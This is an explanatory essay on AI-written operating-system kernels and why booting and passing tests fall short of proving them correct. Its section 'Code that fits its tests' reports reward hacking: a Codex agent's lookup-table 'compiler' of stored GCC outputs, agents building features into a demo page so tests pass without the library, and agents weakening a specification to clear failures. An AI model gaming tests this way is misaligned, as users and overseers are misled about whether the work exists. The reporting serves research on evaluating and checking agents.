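Ginux has a more demanding target because it has to run programs written for another kernel. Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distributions CentOS and Rocky Linux, chose the architecture, requirements and acceptance criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote, tested and debugged the code in one continuous task. Ginux runs selected unmodified programs from two Linux distributions, and it can start Rocky Linux 10's user-mode software up to the stage where several users could log in.

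Linuxiac also reports that Ginux covers 375 of Linux's system calls but fully implements only 82 of them (22%). Another 245 are partially implemented, and the kernel deliberately refuses the remaining 48. Refusing a call is safer than returning zero from a stub, as nanokrnl does, because the program can detect the failure. The partial calls are harder to judge because the same call may work with the options one program uses and fail with those another uses.

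According to Root.cz's *Nové jádro Ginux v Rustu kompatibilní s Linuxem*, Ginux so far runs only in QEMU and has had no security audit. Kurtzer describes it as a research prototype. He published the code, and Linux defines what each call should do, so anyone could compare the two kernels call by call. Linuxiac doesn't mention such a comparison.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 demonstration used the most agents of these projects. More than 1,000 spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* says the agents started from an empty folder and the resulting operating system boots on a laptop, with its own kernel and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* calls the system a working prototype and lists storage, windows, a login screen and an installer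 among its features.

If the accounts are right, the system is ahead of Ginux because it has booted on physical hardware. But all three outlets are relaying Anthropic's announcement, and none says how many tests the system passed, who wrote them or whether anyone outside the company has tried it. A login screen also provides little security unless the kernel keeps one user's programs from accessing another's data. For now, as with Google's system, there is a description and a video but little that outsiders can check.

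### Writing a specification first

*OSFoundry* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary prompts leave out much of what a kernel has to guarantee, such as which lock a thread must hold before it changes shared data. Agents then have to guess these rules from scattered code and comments, and a change that looks right in one place can break something elsewhere.

OSFoundry writes the rules down before the code. For each task, a plan states the goal, what is out of scope, which parts of the code may change and how to recognise success. A specification then covers three things for each module:

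- what the module does, including conditions that must always hold
- what it assumes about other modules and what it promises them in return
- how its threads must coordinate.

One agent writes the plan and specification from the developer's input and any existing code. A second writes the program and tests it in QEMU, a third reviews it, and a fourth incorporates the review findings and the developer's comments before the next round. When a requirement changes, the developer changes the specification, and the system passes the new guarantees on to the modules that depend on them.

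Zhang and colleagues used this method to generate SpecOS, a complete operating system, from about 8,000 lines of specification. It boots and passes all 70 of its functional tests. They then changed the specification to add a graphical interface and three performance improvements, one of which made the affected operation up to 4.41 times as fast.

OSFoundry was also tested on 11 recent Linux bug fixes, where it was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If accuracy means the share of the 11 bugs fixed in a single attempt, OSFoundry fixed only three to five more bugs than Codex, because the only scores that round to that ratio are 7 against 4, 9 against 5 and 11 against 6.

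Zhang and colleagues state that OSFoundry provides no machine-checked proof. Its specifications are structured enough for people and agents to inspect, but the evidence that the code follows them comes from running and reviewing the code. The specifications are also less reliable as a standard because agents may revise either the code or the specification when the two disagree. Changing the specification is sometimes right, since it can be mistaken, but an agent could also remove a failure by weakening the requirement. Agreement between the two is stronger evidence if a person approves every change to the specification.

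### What a reference program adds

The compiler and Bun had the strongest checks of these projects because they could be compared with something people had already written independently of the agents. Compiling a kernel file with GCC could show that the file itself was sound, and Bun's tests recorded how the Zig version was supposed to behave. Bun's suite also made about 1.4 million comparisons, while SpecOS had 70 functional tests and the 38-minute kernel had 14 boot self-tests. Many comparisons in a large suite overlap, so these numbers exaggerate the difference, but it is still very large.

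A reference also makes failures easier to count. Sumner can list 19 regressions because users could tell that something had worked before. Nobody has published a similar figure for Google's system or the Fable 5.2 one, but that isn't evidence that they have fewer faults. With a new operating system, it's often unclear whether odd behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

A reference implementation helps agents write the code as well as helping people check it. Bun's translation started with the hard design decisions already made, so its success doesn't show that agents could design a comparable runtime from scratch. Bun also had an expert supervisor and about 180 times the budget of Google's run, so the better result can't be credited to the tests alone.

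A reference implementation can be wrong, so matching it is not the same as meeting a specification. The old version of Bun had at least 128 bugs despite its test suite, and the agents copied its indexing error. Any test that compared the two versions would pass where they matched, even if the old version was wrong.

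## Why is it faster to produce a working kernel than to establish that it is correct?

One successful run is enough to show that a kernel boots, but testing can't prove that it is correct just by adding more successful runs. A correct kernel has to work on every run that its specification covers, and the next one might fail.

An agent writing a kernel can fail to boot it fifty times, fix something after each failure, and stop as soon as an attempt works. Someone who wants to show that the kernel is correct has to keep checking after it boots.

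Runs of a kernel differ in their inputs, in when interrupts arrive and in the order in which threads run. The inputs alone are too numerous to test exhaustively. A system call with one 64-bit argument can receive 2^64 different values, and testing a billion every second would take about 585 years. Testers instead pick a few values of each kind, such as zero, the largest allowed value and the one after it. This works as long as the kernel handles the untested values the same way as the tested ones.

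### Counting the interleavings

Timing is harder to test than inputs because testers usually don't control it. Suppose two threads each take n steps. Each thread's own steps stay in order, but the processor can switch between the threads at any point. An interleaving is then a sequence of 2n steps, and choosing which n positions belong to the first thread fixes the whole sequence. The number of interleavings is therefore

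C(2n, n) = (2n)! / (n! × n!)

| Steps per thread | Interleavings | Time to run them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | instant |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | about 1.4 × 10^11 | 38 hours |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10^17 | 3,700 years |

With two threads, each extra step per thread multiplies the number of possible interleavings by nearly four. Adding a third thread also increases the number greatly, to about 5.6 × 10^12 for threads of 10 steps each.

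Even a simple operation can hide a serious bug. Suppose a kernel counts how many programs are using a block of memory and frees the block when the count reaches zero. Adding one to the count takes two steps, reading the old value and writing back the new one. If two threads do this at once, their steps can interleave in six ways. In four of them, both threads read the old value before either writes the new one, so the count rises by one instead of two. The kernel may then free the block while a program is still using it. Tests could miss this for months because the two steps are so close together that the threads rarely overlap.

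Many interleavings give the same result, so testing tools don't have to run them all. If one thread writes to A and another writes to B, the order makes no difference. Partial order reduction groups together interleavings that differ only in the order of such independent steps, and tries at least one from each group. *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2024) describes optimal algorithms, meaning ones that run exactly one interleaving per group.

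How much this helps depends on how much data the threads share. If they share nothing, there is only one group. If every step writes to the same variable, no two steps from different threads can swap places, so all C(2n, n) interleavings remain. The exponential growth disappears for some programs and only slows down for others. *Quasi-Optimal Partial Order Reduction* (Nguyen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) gives a program whose number of groups grows only in proportion to its size. The method in *Value-centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2019) needed 9 runs on one benchmark where an earlier optimal algorithm needed 3,628,800, but on another benchmark it needed 3,500 runs at size 5 and 110,380 at size 8.

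A kernel's threads share a lot, including the scheduler's queues, the page tables and the memory allocator. Tools can restrict the search to some of the possible interleavings, such as those with only two or three switches between threads. This finds many bugs but leaves the other interleavings unchecked.

There are too many possible runs to try them all, but a proof can cover every interleaving at once. To prove that the memory count is always right, it is enough to show that threads change it only while holding a particular lock. The work is in finding such a rule and showing that all the relevant code follows it.

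### What makes generation fast

A model writing a kernel has probably seen how to set up page tables and interrupts many times, because these steps are much the same in every kernel for a given processor. The source code of Linux, xv6 and many student kernels is public, and processor manufacturers publish manuals that describe the steps.

In a similar example from compilers, Lattner (2026) concludes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Anthropic's agents effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. As LLVM's creator, he is well placed to recognise its ideas, but he is inferring what was in the training data from the finished code. He saw nothing new in the compiler's design and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

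Models also get quick feedback. A compiler rejects invalid code in seconds, and the 38-minute kernel took about eight seconds to boot in QEMU. Carlini sped up feedback for the agents working on the C compiler with a test script that, by default, ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and different agents got different samples, so together they covered more of the suite. The agents could also work in parallel when there were many separate failures to fix.

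*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, argues that coding models do well where a mechanical check exists, and that having such a check matters more than the task's difficulty. Booting a kernel is difficult, but it is easy to check mechanically whether the kernel has booted.

### Code that fits its tests

An agent trying to pass tests may pass them without doing what they were meant to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 systems programming tasks, including a kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would, without adding new requirements. The researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

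In the clearest case, OpenAI's Codex agent was writing a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that selected between versions, chose the table because it had the higher visible score. Three of the paper's four authors had helped create AIDE, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

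Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call all of these gaps between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but part of the gap probably arises because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. When the agents could see tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler.

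Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps, though the gaps varied a lot. The kernel was the largest task, with a reference version of about 110,000 lines, but the paper doesn't report its score separately. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so models newer than those in the study, which included Claude Opus 4.6, may do better.

The researchers also ran their tests on Anthropic's C compiler, which passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the hidden set. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The GCC torture tests used in its development check only that valid programs work. The paper describes a compiler of 186,000 lines, much larger than the one in Carlini's post, so the researchers may have tested a later version. Lattner noticed a related shortcut. The compiler didn't appear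 to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions, and instead had the parts its tests needed built in.

Tests can also pass without running the code the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs where agents had access to the tests, the page contained its own version of at least one feature, while the library's version was unused or missing. In one of these runs, the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

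Agents without access to the tests wrote real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. Access to the tests therefore improved the code's behaviour but often made it worse as a library. The study was small and covered web code, but a kernel could fail in the same way if its self-tests used a code path that ordinary programs never take.

Scores can be much lower on hidden cases than on visible ones. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other AI agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

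### What makes checking slow

Before checking a kernel, someone has to decide what it should do. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that users usually begin with an informal description, so as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck moves to writing the right formal specification. For a kernel, someone has to turn "keep programs separate" into a precise statement about page tables, devices, shared buffers and data left behind in memory.

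*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of software researchers, warns that requirements can get lost between a person's intention, the prompt and the code, with no record of where. Asking agents to write tests doesn't necessarily help. According to the report, they can produce large test suites that run much of the code but still accept incorrect behaviour.

Many of a kernel's most important properties also depend on several modules. For example, after the kernel takes a page of memory from one program and gives it to another, the first program must no longer be able to read it. The page-table code has to remove the old entry. Each processor core also keeps copies of recent address translations, so the kernel has to make every core discard its copy of the old one before the memory allocator hands the page out again. Each piece of code can look right even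 when the kernel performs these steps in the wrong order, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time could easily miss the mistake.

Reviewers also have to work out what the code was meant to do. A limit of 64 might come from the hardware, a guess or, as in Bun, an unfinished placeholder. A human author can usually explain such a choice, but Burns and colleagues warn that the reasons behind generated code may be lost altogether.

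### Is checking easier than finding?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a moment. By the same logic, checking a kernel should be easier than writing one.

Checking a kernel is easier than producing it if the kernel comes with a formal proof. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, without exploring the kernel's possible runs. But unlike a number's factors, which can be checked by multiplying them, source code alone doesn't contain the evidence that it is correct. Verifying the kernel then requires searching for a proof or a counterexample, which can be harder than writing the code was.

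Software can sometimes search for counterexamples automatically. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool that does this for short access rules. In one example, an engineer expects every request to use a port (a number that identifies a network service) that is either above 1024 or at most 80. The tool finds that port 81 breaks this condition. For other rules, it can prove that no counterexample exists. If a possible fault depends on a custom function that the tool can't interpret, it returns "Inconclusive". Kernels are much harder for such tools to check because they contain loops, pointers and threads.

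Proofs can be hard to find even when the code or specification looks right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that a model could prove equivalence to the reference for only 31% of the model-written specifications that passed every test-based check. Some of the others may also have been equivalent, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that two specifications differ.

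There is some evidence that models are better at recognising mistakes than at avoiding them. In an experiment in *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code, all with proven security flaws, and identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. So asking a model to review its own work is worthwhile. But the models missed the other 19, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Spotting a flaw is also easier than showing that there are none.

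Models are less reliable at writing tests than at judging programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models judged individual programs fairly accurately, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The suites often tested for requirements that weren't in the task. The models chose useful inputs but often got the expected outputs wrong. Replacing those outputs with ones from a reference program produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, but a new kernel often has no reference program.

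The main results came from single attempts without extended reasoning, mostly by open models. With reasoning, Claude Opus closed much of the gap between judging programs and writing tests for them, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

Even a valid proof covers only what its specification states. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models produced code that passed formal verification but ignored instructions about which algorithm to use. If a model also writes the specification, it may leave out a requirement, and *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that verification can then miss the resulting failures.

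### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The same limit applies to any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "unsafe".

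The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when run on x. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program returns 0 for every input. It could then solve Turing's problem:

1. Take any program P and input x.
2. Write a new program R that ignores its own input, runs P on x, discards the result and returns 0.
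3. If P stops on x, R always returns 0. If P runs forever, R never returns anything.
4. Ask the tool whether R returns 0 for every input. Its answer reveals whether P stops on x.

Since Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every P and x, the tool can't exist. Similar constructions work for other properties.

The theorem rules out any tool, including an AI model, that handles every program, always answers and is always right. Every useful tool lacks at least one of these three properties. The verifiers in the Competition on Software Verification may answer "Unknown". Rust's compiler rejects some memory-safe code, which is one reason programmers need unsafe blocks. Google's tool handles only a policy language much simpler than C.

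The theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, which is far too many to examine in practice. A boot test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the kernel prints the right message within 60 seconds on one particular run, which takes at most 60 seconds to find out.

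The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular kernel. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 with verification in mind and proved it correct. Developers can take the same approach with AI-written code by rejecting any module their tools can't verify and asking for a simpler version, which an agent may be able to write in minutes.

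## What do booting and passing tests show about a kernel?

Announcements of new kernels usually report that the code compiles, boots and passes its tests. Each result rules out some faults but not others. The table covers these three results and seven other kinds of evidence, assuming that each check ran properly and found nothing wrong.

| Evidence | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
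|---|---|---|
| Compiling in Rust | Code outside unsafe blocks has no memory errors or data races, as long as the unsafe code is sound | Mistakes in unsafe blocks, and wrong results, deadlocks or missing permission checks anywhere |
| Booting | The start-up sequence worked once on that machine or emulator | Anything start-up doesn't use, other hardware, other timings |
| Self-tests | The code does what its author expected in the cases the author thought of | Overlooked cases, and mistakes that the code and tests share |
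| Independent test suite | The code also does what somebody else expected, in the tested cases | Untested inputs and timings |
| Differential testing | The code gave the same results as a reference program on every input tried | Untried inputs, and faults that the reference shares |
| Fuzzing | Many unusual inputs caused no crash or other failure that the fuzzer can detect | Wrong results without a crash, and code the fuzzer never reached |
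| Miri | The runs it executed had no undefined behaviour | Other runs, assembly code, logic errors |
| loom | A small model of the concurrent code worked in every interleaving explored | Larger cases, and differences between the model and the kernel |
| Bounded model checking | A stated property holds for every input up to a fixed limit | Anything beyond the limit, and properties nobody stated |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification on every run that the specification covers | Mistakes in the specification or in the assumptions about compiler and hardware |

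The later rows can't always replace the earlier ones. For example, booting a kernel once on a particular laptop might reveal that its keyboard driver fails there, which a proof about the scheduler won't reveal.

### What Rust's compiler checks

Rust gives each piece of data a single owner and frees the data when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data, but the compiler allows either several readers or one writer at a time, and it rejects any reference that could outlast the data it points to. These rules prevent double frees, data races and the use of freed memory. Rust also checks array indexes at run time and stops the program if one is out of range. In a kernel, that may halt the whole machine, which is safer than overwriting other data.

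Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026), in *Miri*, attribute about 70% of critical security vulnerabilities to memory-safety violations, so excluding them is valuable.

Correct code that can't satisfy the rules goes in unsafe blocks. The compiler's usual checks still apply there, but the programmer can also follow a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address, or read an array element without checking its position. The programmer must ensure each of these operations is valid.

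If the programmer gets this wrong, the program has undefined behaviour and testing becomes unreliable. Jung and colleagues give the example of a program that wrongly tells the compiler that uninitialised memory contains an integer, then checks that the integer is negative, zero or positive. The check fails with optimisations turned on. Moving the line that prints the integer to just before the check makes the failure disappear, and the program prints 0, but the mistake is still there.

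A kernel can't avoid unsafe code. It has to write to device registers at fixed addresses, give the processor the address of the page tables, and save one thread's registers before loading another's. The compiler can't check what these operations do to the machine.

Mistakes in unsafe code can also affect safe code. Suppose an unsafe block sets up the page tables so that two data structures share the same physical memory. Safe code that writes to one structure then changes the other, even though the compiler accepted that code. Rust narrows the search for the causes of memory errors to the unsafe blocks and whatever they rely on, but the effects can show up anywhere in the kernel.

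### Miri, loom and other tools

Miri looks for undefined behaviour by interpreting a Rust program step by step instead of running it directly on the processor. It tracks things the processor doesn't, such as which bytes the program has initialised and which block of memory each pointer came from. Jung and colleagues tried it on more than 100,000 Rust libraries, and it could run over 70% of the libraries' tests.

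Miri checks one run at a time. If threads can interleave in different ways, a user can repeat the run with different random choices. In two small examples by Jung and colleagues, Miri found a data race in about 90% of runs of one program and a subtler fault in about 25% of runs of the other. The second program wrongly assumed that one thread would see another thread's two writes in the order they were made. A kernel with a fault like that could easily pass a single Miri run.

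Miri also needs a test that triggers the bug. *Yuga* (2023) describes an experiment with 27 planted memory bugs. Miri detected all 27 when the researchers supplied code that triggered them and none when they didn't.

Assembly code is the bigger problem for a kernel. According to *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025), Miri doesn't work on code that uses inline assembly or calls functions written in other languages. The paper's own detector found 8 previously unknown violations of Rust's rules in 10,478 library tests that Miri couldn't run. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025), a post on Jung's blog, reports experimental support for calling functions written in other languages, but Miri doesn't check what happens inside them. Kernel developers can still run parts such as the memory allocator or the object manager under Miri as ordinary programs,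 but they need other checks for the code that switches threads or loads page tables.

Miri samples interleavings, while loom searches them systematically. The developer writes a small test with a few threads, using loom's own versions of Rust's locks and shared variables. loom then reruns the test with the steps in different orders until it has covered every order that could matter or reached a limit. Because the number of interleavings grows quickly, this works for a lock or a queue but not for a whole kernel. Jung's post describes early work on connecting Miri to GenMC, a tool that can enumerate all the behaviours of a concurrent program whose loops have a limit. A kernel's main loop is meant to run forever, so a developer would again have to extract a smaller piece to test.

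A bounded model checker unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, turns the code and the desired property into a logical formula, and searches for an input that breaks the property. For instance, it might show that a memory allocator never hands out the same block twice in any sequence of up to eight requests, whatever their sizes, but it would miss a fault that needs nine requests to appear.

A fuzzer could try sequences of thousands of requests, but only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. It also needs some way to recognise a failure. Crashes and hangs are easy to detect, but a system call can return another user's file without crashing anything, so the fuzzer needs a separate check for that.

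### Why self-tests are weak evidence

Suppose a model writes a kernel that treats each timer tick as one millisecond, but sets the timer to tick four times a millisecond. To sleep for 10 milliseconds, the kernel waits for 10 ticks, which takes only 2.5 milliseconds. If the model then writes a test that counts the ticks during the sleep and converts them to milliseconds in the same way, the test will measure 10 milliseconds and pass. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, but comparing the kernel's clock with the host computer's would.

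Models seem prone to such mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty Python programs from five models and asked the same models to write tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code didn't close the gap.

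Both sets of tests ran over 95% of the programs' lines on average, so coverage is unlikely to explain the difference.

The models were mostly small, and the researchers deliberately kept hard-to-find faults, so the percentages may not apply to a model like Fable 5. The difference between the two conditions is more informative because it appeared in all five models.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar problem. Of the tests that models wrote when shown buggy code, 3.84% accepted the bug and would have rejected the corrected program, while only 2.98% exposed the bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a faulty program compared two types of text object that Java never treats as equal, so the comparison returned "false". The model treated this result as correct and wrote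 a test that required it.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests helps, but the tests can still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults, even when the models had fault-triggering inputs and a description of the intended behaviour.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

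If different models made unrelated mistakes, one could write the kernel and another the tests. Developers could also ask several models for the same component and investigate any disagreement.

In an experiment published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, 27 programmers independently wrote their own versions of the same missile-defence program, and different versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed all 200 acceptance tests.

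They then compared each program with a reference on a million random inputs. This exposed faults in 21 of the 48, although all 48 had perfect scores on the first tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

Most of the failures involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can enclose them if they form a long, thin triangle. Agents made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

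Ron and colleagues still reduced failures by combining the programs. Majority voting within every possible group of three lowered the average from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming-contest problems, where voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

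More capable models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on question-answering benchmarks, more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. That may not hold for code, but it is a reason to be cautious when a second model approves the first one's kernel. Comparing the new kernel with an existing one or a hardware manual is a more independent check, though a model can misread a manual.

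### How much do failure-free runs show?

Repeated testing can put a limit on how often a kernel fails, even when it can't show that the kernel is correct. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a simple model. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

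(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a tester would see n successes in a row less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

For the 200 acceptance tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment, the bound is 1.5%. The worst program that passed them later failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, or about 1%, which is within the bound. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. Most of the faulty programs failed on a few hundred inputs per million, and a program that fails on 400 per million has a 92% chance of passing.

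The same calculation works for hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. To support that with 95% confidence, a tester would need 3 × 10^9 hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 machines at once would reduce the time to about 34 years.

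Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another method. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A 50% chance of surviving 10^9 hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of testing without a failure. For a stricter requirement of one failure in 10^10 hours, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years before one failed.

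Testing for this long would matter because some faults cause errors extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also add a new one, so the earlier failure-free hours don't automatically count for the new version.

Modest targets are much easier to reach. To support a claim of no more than one failure per year of operation, a tester needs three years of operation without a failure, which 1,000 emulators could provide in a little over a day. Agents could probably set up such a test without much trouble, though it would need a realistic workload and a reliable way to detect failures.

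The 14 self-tests in the 38-minute kernel don't fit this model. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 19% for n = 14, but it means very little here. Littlewood and Strigini explain that tests must be statistically representative of real use, and that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Fable 5 chose its own tests, and the kernel couldn't yet run outside programs, so there was no real use to represent. Each test also checked a different feature only once, and repeating the tests under the same conditions would mostly repeat the same runs.

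A scripted test may still find a particular bug faster than random testing. A programmer who suspects that the largest allowed address causes trouble, for example, can test that address directly. But the programmer can't tell from a pass how often the kernel would fail in use.

### A bug that needs two processors

Suppose a kernel has a flag that becomes true when a disk read finishes. A thread that needs the data calls a wait routine:

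1. Check the flag. If it is true, return.
2. Join the list of waiting threads and go to sleep.

When the data arrives, the kernel runs a signal routine:

1. Set the flag to true.
2. Wake every thread on the waiting list.

On one processor core, the code works every time because the kernel turns interrupts off during the wait routine. This prevents a switch to other code between checking the flag and adding the thread to the list. If the signal has already set the flag, the thread returns without waiting. Otherwise, the thread is already on the list when the signal comes, and the signal wakes it.

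Turning interrupts off affects only the core that does it. With a second core, the steps can happen in this order:

| Step | Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the flag and finds it false | |
| 2 | | Sets the flag to true |
| 3 | | Finds the waiting list empty and wakes nobody |
| 4 | Joins the list and goes to sleep | |

The thread now sleeps forever because the only signal came before it joined the list. Programmers call this a lost wake-up. QEMU emulates one core by default, so a boot test with default settings would never reveal it.

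Adding a core wouldn't guarantee that a test finds the bug. Suppose 50 nanoseconds pass between the two steps of the wait routine, and the signal arrives at a random moment within the surrounding millisecond. The chance of losing the wake-up is 1 in 20,000. A self-test that waits once would almost always pass, but on a server that waits 1,000 times a second, a thread would fail to wake about every 20 seconds.

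Rust's compiler would accept this code if the flag and the list were each safe for threads to share. Miri would report no undefined behaviour. loom could find the bug quickly, since two routines of two steps each have only six interleavings and one of them causes the hang. But a loom test needs a stand-in for turning interrupts off. If the stand-in stopped every other thread, as turning interrupts off does on a single core, loom would miss the bug. Fable 5 made a related mistake in its host tests when it gave all the threads one shared interrupt level.

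The usual fix is a lock that both routines must hold. The waiting thread keeps the lock from the moment it checks the flag until it is on the list and asleep, so the signal can't arrive in between.

### When is "unknown correctness" good enough?

If a kernel boots and passes its own tests, we still don't know whether it is correct. The results aren't evidence of a fault, but they aren't a good reason to rely on the kernel either. New systems code usually contains bugs, so the kernel probably has some, though we don't know where they are or how much they matter.

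Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that claims of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects.

Teaching is a reasonable use for an unverified kernel. Students can read the code, break it and repair it, and if it crashes they only have to restart it. The teacher should still check any routine that the class will treat as an example of good practice, since code that can lose a wake-up looks much like correct code.

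An analyst could also use the kernel to observe a suspicious program inside an emulator with no network connection or private data. The emulator has to contain the program, so it belongs to the trusted computing base, but the kernel doesn't have to. If the program tries to delete files, the analyst has learned something useful. If it does nothing, the analyst can't conclude that it is harmless, because the kernel might lack a function the program needs.

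The same kernel would be unsuitable for a server that keeps several customers' data apart, where a missing permission check could go unnoticed.

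## Can code review keep up, by people or by AI?

Code review can find faults that no test triggers. For example, tests can easily overlook a missing permission check that someone reading the code may notice. The main limit on review is how much code people have time to read.

### How long reading takes

Reading speed depends on the code and the reader, so the table gives the time for one careful reading at three assumed speeds. At 200 lines an hour, a reader averages 18 seconds per line.

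| Lines read per hour | 38-minute kernel (5,100 lines) | Ginux (139,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 hours | 1,390 hours |
| 200 | 26 hours | 695 hours |
| 400 | 13 hours | 348 hours |

At the middle reading speed, reading the kernel that Fable 5 wrote in 38 minutes takes about 40 times as long as writing it did. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Ginux in 11 days. Reading it once in 11 days would take 16 people, each reading four hours a day.

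One reading won't find every fault. Suppose each reader finds half the faults still in the code. Two readings then leave a quarter of them, and it takes seven to leave less than 1%. Seven readings would take about 180 hours for the small kernel and nearly 4,900 for Ginux. Getting below 1% would probably take longer in practice, because readers tend to overlook the same faults and those that survive the first readings are the hardest to see.

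### A company that doubled its output

When there is too much code to review, people can review less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

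By April 2026, the company's active developers were each opening, on average, 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
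| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. If the percentages and the volume figures start from about the same date, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

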